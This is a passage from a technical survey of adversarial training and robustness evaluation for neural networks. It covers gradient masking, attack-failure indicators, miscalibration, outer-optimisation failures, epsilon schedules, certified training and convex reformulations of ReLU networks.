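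One sign of a weak attack is that a single-step attack beats a multi-step one. Mianjy and Arora saw this on an ordinarily trained network that distinguished zeros from ones. Its error was 23.6% under FGSM but only 3.3% under PGD, so PGD failed to find adversarial examples that existed for at least a fifth of the digits. This sign doesn't appear when masking defeats only the single-step attack. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), a network trained with FGSM ended with 94.2% accuracy under FGSM and 1.5% under PGD-10. The multi-step attack was stronger, as expected, even though the attack used in training had become useless (a case of catastrophic overfitting). Accuracy on unaltered images does expose the problem, because it was only 75.4%, lower than the accuracy under FGSM.

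Attacks that don't use the network's own gradients should also do worse than direct ones. The usual test is to perturb images to fool a substitute network, then try them on the network being evaluated. On the small CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues trained in the standard way, accuracy was 65.6% under transferred PGD and 40.0% under direct PGD, as expected. But transferred attacks are often weak, so a direct attack can beat them and still be poor. Random sampling has the same limitation. If 100,000 random points include one that fools the network and the gradient attack missed it, the gradient attack has failed, but finding none is only weak evidence that the gradient attack works.

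With no limit on ε, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can turn the input into an example of another class. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this test to defences that compress images before classifying them. Only one model survived 400 steps of PGD with a large ε. Replacing its gradient with random noise gave a similar accuracy, so the gradient had been almost useless to the attack. The paper treats a model's defeat at a large ε as a sign that its robustness at a smaller ε is more likely to be genuine. This is fairly weak evidence, because an attack that finds large damaging changes may still miss small ones.

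The true robust loss can't fall as ε grows, since every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. In the ballot study, a second ResNet-20 had 16.8% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at ε = 4/255 and 64.7% at ε = 16/255. The changes found at the smaller ε would have worked at the larger one, so the attack at 16/255 missed a successful change for at least 47.9% of the images. A loss that stays flat could be real or could mean that the attack failed. A linear classifier in the same study stayed at 50.0% accuracy from ε = 4/255 to ε = 16/255, and this plateau was real, because small changes made it classify every blank bubble as filled but erasing a real mark took much larger ones.

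### Automatic checks and their blind spots

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned such signs into six automatic tests. Two examine the loss surface, one for missing or zero gradients and the other for a loss that varies by more than 10% within a tiny neighbourhood of the input. A third checks whether the best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps. A fourth detects a bug they found in the four most popular attack libraries, which return the last point of the search even if an earlier one fooled the network. The fifth detects attacks that succeed on a substitute model but not on the real one, and the sixth detects attacks that fail even with no limit on ε.

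The indicators are useful because they help identify how to fix the attack. Defensive distillation drives a network's output probabilities to extremes. On a network trained this way, the zero-gradient test fired, and attacking the logits directly reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%. An ensemble of networks had 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, but the test for unfinished attacks fired, and a hundred steps reduced accuracy to zero. No indicator fired on an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy.

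Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. They ran an unconstrained attack on six published robust models, and it failed on at least two of ten test images for each model. They concluded that the models' robustness figures were unreliable. The attack's failures show that the search can get stuck, but not how many damaging changes it missed within the much smaller box at ε = 8/255.

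A common check is to give the attack more steps and restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) found that this lowered accuracy only slightly and took this as a sign that its model was free of masking. But extra steps don't help when the gradient is zero, so a completely masked network can pass this check most easily. *DRIFT* (2025) tests for this by measuring the length of the gradient and comparing the slope it predicts with the actual change in the loss over tiny steps in ten random directions. Agreement rules out vanished or wrongly computed gradients, but the loss could still bend sharply a little further away.

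A defence can show none of the five warning signs of Athalye and colleagues and still be less robust than it appears. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined one such defence, which adds random noise to the weights of an adversarially trained network. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under PGD-10 from 65.4% to 70.3%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 62.7%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend adding this averaging to the checklist, but warn that it may still miss some cases. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, lists gradient masking as a problem that is still evolving, with no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic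 systems.

### Confidence mistaken for robustness

A network can appear robust because its probabilities are extreme. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under an attack that swaps words, its accuracy was 17.8%. They then divided all its logits by a very small positive number, called the temperature, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 and 1. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 54.4%. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so the model still gave the same answer to every possible review, and the same word swaps would still have caused errors.

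An attacker can undo the effect. Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that best fitted the model's probabilities to the labels of some held-out reviews, attacked the rescaled model, and tried the resulting texts on the original model. Its accuracy returned to 17.8%.

Adversarial training can produce the same illusion by accident. The method of Latorre and colleagues, adapted to text, gave 56.5% accuracy under attack, but only 18.4% after calibration. The overconfidence was traced to a step that normalises the gradient during training. PGD training with the same step reached 58.0%, but only 17.7% after calibration, no better than ordinary training. Some gains survived calibration. A model trained at a temperature of 200 kept 26.8% accuracy, against 18.8% for the equivalent model trained at the usual temperature of 1.

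Two of the earlier checks worked poorly here. Examples transferred from the ordinary model reduced the apparent robustness, but not to its true level. Attacks that use only the model's outputs, not its gradients, were also less effective, because the probabilities they rely on hardly changed from one trial text to the next.

Overconfidence also distorts FOSC, because FOSC is proportional to the gradient. Suppose a two-class network's logit for the correct class is 10 higher than the other logit. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves every decision unchanged but shrinks the cross-entropy gradient, and therefore FOSC, by a factor of about 10³⁸. When FOSC is very low, evaluators should therefore check the network's confidence before concluding that the attack has converged.

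### Attacks that maximise the wrong quantity

Even a perfect search can miss mistakes if it maximises the wrong quantity. Robey and colleagues make this objection to attacks that maximise cross-entropy. When a network makes a mistake, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The share of mistakes is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. Weight updates that lower this limit can force the number of mistakes down, but an attack can raise the limit without causing any mistakes.

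In the earlier three-class example, such an attack chose a harmless change over a damaging one. With ten classes, the difference in loss can be much larger. A correct answer with a probability of 0.11, just ahead of the other classes, has a loss of 2.21, while a mistake that leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.49 has a loss of 0.71. If the attack picks the change that leaves the answer correct, the inner gap is zero, so no measure of convergence can reveal the error.

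The objection doesn't apply when the true robust loss is very low. If R(θ) is 0.07, allowed changes to the inputs can cause mistakes on at most about a tenth of the training examples. But once the loss exceeds 0.69, the upper limit on that share is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

As a remedy, Robey and colleagues give the attack its own objective. For each wrong class j, they define the negative margin as the logit of class j minus the logit of the correct class, so a positive value means the model has made a mistake. They prove that an attack that finds the largest negative margin over all wrong classes and all allowed changes will find a mistake whenever one exists. The weight updates still minimise cross-entropy at the perturbed inputs. Because the attack and the weight updates no longer have exactly opposite objectives, the problem becomes a non-zero-sum game.

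The BETA attack searches separately for the best change towards each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, the accuracies measured with BETA were within 0.17 percentage points of those measured with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. BETA used 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. An existing attack that also targets the wrong classes one by one did at least as well as BETA on every model, so BETA's results are probably due to targeting in general.

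The benefit for training is less clear. Measured by the lowest accuracy that any of the five test attacks found, the network trained with ten steps of BETA reached 44.3% at its best checkpoint, against 43.6% for PGD-10. At the end of training, the figures were 44.1% and 39.5%. BETA's main advantage was thus that it largely avoided robust overfitting, a common decline in robustness late in training. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the mismatch between cross-entropy and error, but their evidence is from one architecture on one dataset. BETA also searches separately for each wrong class, which multiplies the computation per attack by nine on CIFAR-10. The margin is no easier to maximise in principle than cross-entropy, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* leaves a convergence analysis of BETA to future work.

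With only two classes, the mismatch disappears, and Mianjy and Arora's replacement loss, which they call the reflected loss, changes only the gradient's length. This explains why, in their experiment with zeros and ones, reflecting the loss raised the error that PGD found on the ordinarily trained network from 3.3% to 28.6%, while a multi-step attack that uses only the gradient's sign found 28.6% with either loss.

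With more classes, they direct the reflected loss at the most likely wrong class, and they show by example that this can fail. Suppose an input has coordinates x₁ and x₂, and the logits are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂. At (1, 0) the logits are 2, 1 and 0, so the second class is the most likely wrong one. No change of length up to 0.3 lets it overtake the first. But adding 0.3 to x₂ raises the third logit to 3, which causes a mistake that a search over every wrong class would find.

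On CIFAR-10, the choice of loss made almost no difference to the training results. After training with 16 attack steps at ε = 8/255, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 48.9% for ordinary cross-entropy and 48.8% for the reflected version. The number of attack steps used in training mattered far more. With cross-entropy, accuracy was 20.1% for two steps, 34.2% for four, and 48.9% for both 16 and 32.

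## The view that the weight updates are the first thing to suspect

Several researchers have argued that the outer minimisation often fails even when the attack is good. In the clearest cases, training ends with a loss close to that of a model that ignores its input, which is about 2.30 for ten classes.

### Small networks that predict one class

Mądry and colleagues produced such runs in 2017 when they varied the size of their MNIST network. They started with two filters in the first convolutional layer, four in the second and 64 hidden units, then repeatedly doubled these numbers. With ε = 0.3, some small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The researchers blamed limited capacity, because a robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each example on the correct side of its decision boundary,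 which can require a much more complicated boundary than keeping single points there.

The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a failure of the optimiser. A constant model has no inner gap, so its training loss of 2.30 is R* plus the outer gap. The network is too small for the task if R* is 2.30, but large enough if R* is 0.50, in which case the remaining 1.80 is outer gap. Success on unaltered digits doesn't show which explanation is right, because that task is easier and has its own optimum. The lower losses of larger networks don't show it either, because widening a network can lower R* by letting it represent more functions, but can also make good weights easier to find.

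Liu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, which kept the networks fixed and changed only the training. Their MNIST networks had the same numbers of filters and hidden units as those in the 2017 series. With ε held at 0.4, networks two and four times as wide as the smallest one failed to converge, even at the learning rate that worked best for a constant ε. When ε instead rose gradually from zero to 0.4, networks of these sizes trained successfully. Any network that resists changes of up to 0.4 also resists changes of up to 0.3, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the 2017 collapses at these sizes.

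Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to dead layers. A ReLU neuron is dead if it outputs zero for every training input. Adversarial training tends to favour dead neurons, because a perturbation can't change their output. If every neuron in a layer is dead, the later layers receive the same values whatever the input, and no gradient reaches the earlier ones. The updates can then only replace one constant classifier with another. Narrow layers are more at risk. If each neuron were independently dead with probability one half, a layer of four would be entirely dead one time in sixteen, but a layer of 64 almost never.

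They also point to researchers who obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones, so good weights exist for some small architectures, even where training from scratch at a constant ε doesn't find them.

### What a rescued run proves

A change to training can reveal an outer failure only if the architecture, training data, loss function and final ε all stay the same, so that R* is unchanged. Raising ε gradually to its final value meets this condition, but widening the network or using a smaller final ε does not.

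Write θ_s for the weights of the stuck run and θ_r for those of the rescued one. The true loss of the stuck weights is at least A(θ_s), and R* is at most the true loss of the rescued weights. Therefore

outer gap of θ_s ≥ A(θ_s) − A(θ_r) − inner gap of θ_r

Suppose the average loss under attack is 2.30 at the end of the stuck run and 0.50 at the end of the rescued one. The stuck run then had an outer failure, unless the attack on the rescued network underestimates its average loss by 1.80 or more. Stronger attacks on the rescued network can make such a large underestimate less plausible, and a proven upper bound below 2.30 on its average loss can rule it out.

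The rescue gives a lower limit on the old run's outer gap. It doesn't show how large the new run's gap is, so the new weights may still not be optimal.

### How a large ε slows the start and roughens the end

A model with a single weight shows both of the effects that Liu and colleagues describe. They sketch the loss log(1 + e^(θx)) for one input at x = 1, which falls as θ becomes more negative. An attacker who can move x by ε changes it to

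log(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|))

Common initialisation schemes start the weights close to zero. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss is (1 − ε)/2 on the negative side and (1 + ε)/2 on the positive side. Without an attacker, both slopes are 0.5. At ε = 0.6 they are 0.2 and 0.8. The loss can still approach zero if θ becomes very negative, but training starts more slowly because the initial slope in that direction is less than half as steep. At ε = 1.2 the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1. The attacker can now flip the sign of the input, so the loss rises in both directions and no optimiser could improve on θ = 0. A weak early gradient can therefore occur whether the task is feasible or impossible.

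The difference between the two slopes is exactly ε, so the kink at zero becomes sharper as ε grows. It arises because the worst input jumps from one end of its range to the other when θ changes sign. For a general model, Liu and colleagues assume that the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most L_θθ per unit of movement in the weights and by at most L_θx per unit of movement in the input. They prove that

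‖∇R(θ₁) − ∇R(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx

In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearby weights have similar gradients. In adversarial training the last term remains no matter how close the weights are, because the worst input can jump by up to 2ε. Liu and colleagues call this effect gradient scattering.

They also prove an upper bound on how often large gradients occur during a long run of stochastic gradient descent with a suitably small step. For any γ of at least 2, the chance of a gradient longer than γεL_θx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4). This is one third at γ = 4 and about 5% at γ = 10. In ordinary training, the same theorem implies that the gradient goes to zero. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the claim that gradients stay large in adversarial training has to rest on experiments.

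### What Liu and colleagues measured

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with values of ε up to 8/255. During the first 2,000 weight updates, the gradients were smaller at larger ε, the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly, and the training error under attack took longer to fall. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but grew with ε, so the weights were still fluctuating at larger ε. The same pattern appeared on MNIST.

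The final gradient can be large even when the weights are good. In the one-weight model at ε = 1.2, the gradient is −0.1 on one side of the optimum and 1.1 on the other, however close the weight gets, so an optimiser with a fixed step size keeps jumping across the optimum. Smaller steps would bring the weight closer. This may help explain why the 2017 training curve dropped sharply whenever the step size was reduced.

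Liu and colleagues then measured how sharply the loss curves around the final weights, using the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues increased with ε, and differences in the scale of the loss did not explain this. To test whether abrupt changes in the perturbations caused the curvature, they moved the weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations PGD found. The perturbations stayed very similar and the error hardly changed along a random direction, but along the most curved direction the perturbations changed sharply and the error rose. PGD's random starts can't easily explain this difference, since they affected both comparisons.

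They also looked for low-loss paths between pairs of separately trained networks. For ordinary training or a small ε they found nearly flat paths, but at larger ε the paths crossed regions of higher loss. This suggests that an optimiser would have more trouble moving from one minimum to a better one. They had to find each path by optimisation and may have missed a flatter one, so this evidence is weaker than the curvature measurements.

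All these measurements are of the loss under PGD, which Liu and colleagues treat as a good estimate of the true robust loss. Using this estimate instead of the true loss matters little for explaining failed training runs, because the optimiser minimises the same estimate.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reaches a similar conclusion by examining the noise in the weight updates. Gradients are larger and vary more between examples in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which slows the momentum-based gradient descent that most adversarial training uses. The paper proposes an optimiser that regularises how much each example contributes to the average gradient, and proves that the optimiser's convergence rate doesn't depend on this variance.

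### How much a gradual ε helps

The schedules of Liu and colleagues start at zero, rise to the target linearly or along a cosine curve, and then stay there. On CIFAR-10, both schedules reached the target of 8/255 halfway through the 200 epochs. On MNIST, with a target of 0.4 and 100 epochs, the linear schedule reached the target at epoch 50 and the cosine schedule at about epoch 61.

The table gives the percentage of test images that single networks misclassified. The gradient attack uses the cross-entropy loss and 100 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients.

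| Network and target ε | Schedule | No attack | AutoPGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | constant | 1.56 | 15.18 | 19.58 |
| | cosine | 1.08 | 14.36 | 16.78 |
| | linear | 1.06 | 13.91 | 17.05 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | constant | 28.25 | 58.18 | 54.37 |
| | cosine | 25.06 | 57.83 | 53.95 |
| | linear | 23.56 | 57.74 | 53.66 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | constant | 18.62 | 57.26 | 50.59 |
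| | cosine | 18.43 | 56.16 | 49.60 |
| | linear | 18.55 | 55.69 | 49.66 |

Where training at a constant ε already works, the schedules bring modest gains. On MNIST, the error under Square Attack falls by about 2.5 to 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the gains under attack are at most about 1.6 points, and VGG benefits mainly on unaltered images. Under an attack that maximises a difference between logits, VGG's error was slightly higher with the cosine schedule than with a constant ε (58.88% against 58.65%). Liu and colleagues also combined three networks saved during one run, which reduced ResNet-18's error under AutoPGD from 57.26% to 50.29% even at a constant ε. The schedules reduced it by only about another half a point, so most of the headline improvement on that network came from the combination.

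These are errors on test images, so they are only indirect evidence about the outer gap. A schedule could make a network generalise better without lowering its training loss. On MNIST, Square Attack also finds more mistakes than AutoPGD even though it uses no gradients, which is a sign of gradient masking. Square Attack still leaves more than 80% of the digits correctly classified, far more than a constant classifier would get right.

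The schedules matter more for whether training works at all. On MNIST they gave good results over a wider range of learning rates, speeding up training at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. To test whether any gentle start would work, Liu and colleagues kept ε at 0.4 and raised the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs, with five runs per setting. At a final rate of 0.0001, the results were worse than with a gradual increase in ε. At 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs did well and others failed to converge. So the size of the perturbations seems to be the main problem early in training, more than the size of the weight updates.

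Later methods have adopted the idea. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives some training examples a larger ε than others and trains with ε/2 for the initial epochs so that the model doesn't get stuck near its starting point.

### A perfect attack and a step in the wrong direction

The updates can also go wrong for a reason unrelated to the starting point. Latorre and colleagues showed that the descent claim Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem can fail when several perturbations tie for worst.

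Their counterexample has one weight x, one perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss xδ, so the worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so each is a worst case. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to x is 1 and the update makes x negative. The worst-case loss then rises, whatever the learning rate.

The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. Its conclusion, that the loss must fall when they move the opposite way, would follow for a smooth function, but a function at the bottom of a V rises in both directions.

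An example with two weights shows that the error isn't confined to optimal weights. Suppose two perturbations both give a loss of 1, and that their losses change with the weights as

ℓ₁ = 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and ℓ₂ = 1 − θ₁ + θ₂

At θ = (0, 0) the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). If the attack returns the first perturbation, a step of size 0.1 against its gradient lowers ℓ₁ to 0.5 but raises ℓ₂ to 1.1. If it returns the second, ℓ₂ falls to 0.8 but ℓ₁ rises to 1.1. The true robust loss therefore rises in both cases, even though the attack was perfect and better weights exist.

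A safe direction has to lower both losses. The steepest such direction is opposite the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which here is (0, 1), with weights of one third and two thirds. A step of 0.1 in that direction lowers both losses to 0.9. Latorre and colleagues based their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this reading of the theorem. DDi approximates the set of worst perturbations with several that the attack finds, then looks for a direction that lowers the loss for all of them.

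The ordinary method does recover in this example, because after the first step the attack finds the other perturbation:

| Update | Ordinary: weights | Ordinary: robust loss | Corrected: weights | Corrected: robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.0 | (0, 0) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (−0.2, −0.1) | 1.1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.9 | (0, −0.2) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0, −0.3) | 0.7 | (0, −0.3) | 0.7 |

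After three updates both methods reach the same weights, so a single step can raise the loss while the sequence still makes progress. The losses here are linear in the weights, so the same isn't guaranteed for a deep network, but the example shows why training can succeed even when a claim about each step is false.

Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties seem common. In a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Volkan Cevher, a co-author of both papers, showed that attacks from different starting points ended at clearly distinct perturbations with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had found the same in 2017 and took it as evidence that PGD solves the inner problem. The finding also undermines their argument for the weight updates, which is guaranteed to hold only if the worst perturbation is unique. With a near-tie, the learning rate matters. If ℓ₂ started at 0.98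 instead of 1, a step against the first gradient would lower the robust loss only if its size were below 0.02.

### The results and cost of the corrected direction

On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD training and made networks robust faster early on, provided they had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales a layer's values using the current batch). Although DDi fixes the argument, PGD training still did better on the usual architectures, which have ReLU units and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain why.

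It also takes more computation, because each update needs several worst-case perturbations, each with its own attack and its own gradient with respect to the weights. The method then solves a small optimisation problem to combine the gradients. Even so, the result is guaranteed to be a descent direction only if the perturbations found represent all the worst ones.

Little of DDi's apparent gain on film reviews remained after calibration. Raina and colleagues tried four attacks that change words or characters. Under these attacks, the calibrated DDi model was only 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one, with standard deviations between runs of up to 3.4 points. A model trained with both PGD and gradient normalisation beat DDi on three of the four attacks. These results cover only one kind of task, and the attacks change discrete text while the training perturbs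 its numerical representation, but they offer little support for the idea that wrong descent directions are what limits robustness in practice.

### When the weights chase the last attack

In the counterexample xδ, training also fails if the weight responds too strongly to each attack. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the weight and the attacker take turns making the best reply to each other. If δ = 1, the best weight is x = −1. The attacker replies with δ = −1, the best weight becomes x = 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The robust loss is 1 every time, while x = 0 would give zero. The whole loss is outer gap because every attack is optimal.

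*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that such alternation can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, in a statistical model with robust and non-robust features. The game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust, so good weights exist but the procedure can fail to find them. The paper also reports non-convergence in experiments. Standard adversarial training takes one small step per attack instead of a full best reply, which makes this cycling milder. In the toy problem, it would end up oscillating around zero at a distance set by the learning rate.

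### How a poor maximiser misleads the update

An imperfect attack adds its own error to the weight gradient. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) bounds this error in terms of how far the perturbation falls short of the best one, and uses that bound in a convergence guarantee for the weights.

The dependence is easy to derive if the loss is strongly concave in the input, with curvature at least μ. A perturbation at distance r from the worst one then has a loss at least μr²/2 lower, so r is at most √(2 × inner gap / μ). If the weight gradient changes by at most L_θx per unit of movement in the input, then

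gradient error ≤ L_θx √(2 × inner gap / μ)

With both constants equal to 1, an inner gap of 0.02 allows a gradient error of up to 0.2. Cutting the gap a hundredfold, to 0.0002, cuts the permitted error only tenfold. An attack whose loss is close to the maximum can therefore still distort the updates noticeably, especially late in training, when the true gradient may be small.

Strong concavity also rules out ties, since it leaves only one maximum. In the two-perturbation example, the inner gap is zero but the gradient at either perturbation points the wrong way, so the formula fails. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* notes that practitioners usually stop the attack early and don't try to find the best perturbation. In its runs of AutoPGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images, the step at which the attack found its highest loss varied widely between images. A fixed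 number of steps will therefore leave some examples much further from their worst case than others, and the update averages the gradients from all of them.

### Certified training without an attack

Certified training can be used to study the weight updates without an attack, because it minimises a proven upper bound on the loss under all allowed changes to the input. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Its bound is loose because it does not track how values depend on each other. If two neurons both output x and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but for x between −0.1 and 0.1 the computed interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Tighter methods use linear bounds to track this dependence.

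Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with loose interval bounds often gave higher certified robustness than training with tighter bounds, although one would expect the opposite. If one bound is at least as tight as another for all weights, a lower final training loss with the looser bound would prove, without any attack, that the weight updates had failed to minimise the loss under the tighter one. Suppose training with the loose bound reaches a loss of 0.6 and training with the tight one stops at 0.8. At the first network's weights, the tight bound gives a loss of at most 0.6, so the second run stopped at least 0.2 above the lowest value of its own objective.

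The published comparisons are less conclusive than this because they usually measure certified accuracy on test data. Methods that are tighter on average are also not necessarily tighter for all weights.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two other properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. Continuity means that a small change in the weights cannot make a bound jump, and sensitivity is how strongly the bound reacts to such a change. Jumps can occur in a common linear method. When a ReLU neuron's input can range from l below zero to u above it, the method bounds the output from below by the line y = 0 if −l is larger than u, and by y = x otherwise. With l = −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the lowest value on this line from 0 to −1. Interval bounds stay at 0 in both cases. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter methods, but improving one property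 often made another worse.

If a rough objective is the problem, smoothing it should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and evens out sharp variation. With this change, tight bounds outperformed the leading certified training methods on the same architectures in many settings. This is strong evidence that the earlier difficulty with tight bounds lay in the optimisation. One version of the smoothing needs no gradients, so it works even with bounds that can't be differentiated, but it needs much more computation than the gradient-based version.

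## The view that the problem should be replaced by a convex one

Better attacks and weight updates can improve an adversarial training run, but they don't show how close the run came to the lowest attainable loss. Bai and colleagues propose replacing the training problem with a convex one, for which a solver can find a solution and prove that it is optimal.

Supporters of this view start from the fact that a stalled run may or may not have reached the best weights. Repeating the run with other settings helps only if a new run reaches a lower loss. The result of PGD training depends on the starting weights and at least five settings (the number of epochs, the batch size, the step size for the weights, and the number and size of the attack steps). Even ten runs that end at the same high loss may all have failed in the same way.

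The choice of algorithm matters much less when the problem is convex. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) point out in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* that off-the-shelf solvers reliably reach the global optimum without tuning.

### Convexity and proofs of optimality

A function F is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For any a and b, and any t between 0 and 1,

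F((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)F(a) + tF(b)

Suppose F is lower at b than at a. By the inequality, moving a fraction t of the way from a to b lowers F by at least t(F(a) − F(b)). So F is lower at points arbitrarily close to a, and a can't be a local minimum. Every local minimum of a convex function is therefore a global one. The argument also works with constraints, as long as the set of allowed points contains the line segment between any two of its members.

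Even a network with one neuron lacks this property. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, use the example of a single training input x = 1 with target 1. The neuron has input weight u and output weight α, and the objective is

(1 − max(u, 0)·α)² + ½(u² + α²)

The objective's lowest value is 0.75, at u = α = 1/√2. But if u starts negative, the neuron is off and only the penalty has a gradient. Gradient descent with small steps then shrinks both weights towards zero without changing the sign of u, and the objective converges to 1.

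The output depends only on the product of the two weights, which suggests a change of variables. Let v stand for uα if the output weight is positive, and let w stand for u|α| if it is negative. The penalty ½(u² + α²) is never less than |uα|, and equals it when both weights have the same size. The problem becomes

minimise (1 − v + w)² + v + w, with v ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0

This problem is convex. Its optimum is again 0.75, at v = ½ and w = 0, and splitting v evenly recovers u = α = 1/√2.

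A short calculation proves that nothing lower is possible. Write r for the error 1 − v + w. Since (r − s)² can't be negative, r² is at least 2sr − s² for any number s. Substituting this into the objective gives

objective ≥ 2s − s² + (1 − 2s)v + (1 + 2s)w

For s from −0.5 to 0.5, both brackets are non-negative, so the objective is at least 2s − s² for every allowed v and w. Choosing s = 0.25 proves a lower bound of 0.4375, and s = 0.5 raises it to 0.75, which matches the value already found.

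The number s is a multiplier, or dual variable, and the dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the highest lower bound. No dual value can exceed any value of the original objective, which is called weak duality. The difference between a candidate solution's objective value and a dual value is the duality gap, and the candidate can be at most that far above the optimum. Suppose a solver stops at v = 0.6, where the objective is 0.76. Taking s = 0.4 gives a lower bound of 0.64, so the candidate is at most 0.12 above the optimum. The actual difference is 0.01, but we can compute the bound without knowing the optimum.

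Weak duality also holds for non-convex problems, but the best lower bound it gives may be well below the true optimum. For convex problems, the two are normally equal. Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy every inequality constraint strictly, is enough to guarantee this.

### From a ReLU network to a convex program

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network with many inputs and neurons has a convex program of the same kind. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let neuron j have input weights uⱼ and output weight αⱼ. Ordinary training minimises

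ℓ( Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊ αⱼ , y ) + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²)

where (·)₊ turns negative entries into zero, y holds the labels and ℓ is any convex loss. A column of ones in X can take the place of bias terms.

The derivation begins with the activation pattern of a neuron, the record of which training inputs switch it on. As a diagonal matrix D, the pattern has a 1 for each input that switches the neuron on and a 0 for each of the others. For weights with this pattern, (Xu)₊ = DXu, which is linear in u. The matrix 2D − I has +1 and −1 in the corresponding places, so the weights that fit the pattern are those with

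(2D − I)Xu ≥ 0

These are linear inequalities, one per training input. If two weight vectors satisfy them, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either.

The output weight α can now be merged with the input weights u into a single vector. A neuron with positive α contributes DXv to the output, where v = αu. A neuron with negative α contributes −DXw, where w = |α|u. As in the one-neuron example, the penalty for a neuron is at least β times the length of v or w, and rescaling u and α in opposite directions achieves this minimum.

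One v and one w per pattern are enough. If several neurons share a pattern and the sign of their output weight, a single neuron with the sum of their vectors gives the same outputs on the training data. The triangle inequality ensures that its penalty is no larger. With P possible patterns D₁ to D_P, the program is

minimise ℓ( Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) , y ) + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

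The predictions are linear in the variables, the loss is convex in the predictions, and the penalty is convex. The penalty adds up the lengths of the vectors rather than their squared lengths. This kind of group norm tends to set whole vectors to zero, so the solution uses few of the available patterns.

To recover a network from the solution, each non-zero vᵢ becomes a neuron with

u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and α = √‖vᵢ‖

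and each non-zero wᵢ becomes one with u = wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖ and α = −√‖wᵢ‖. The network must be wide enough to hold these neurons. Some optimal solution needs at most n + 1 of them, however many patterns there are. For a narrower network, the program's optimum is still a valid lower bound, because the conversion from neurons to vectors works at any width.

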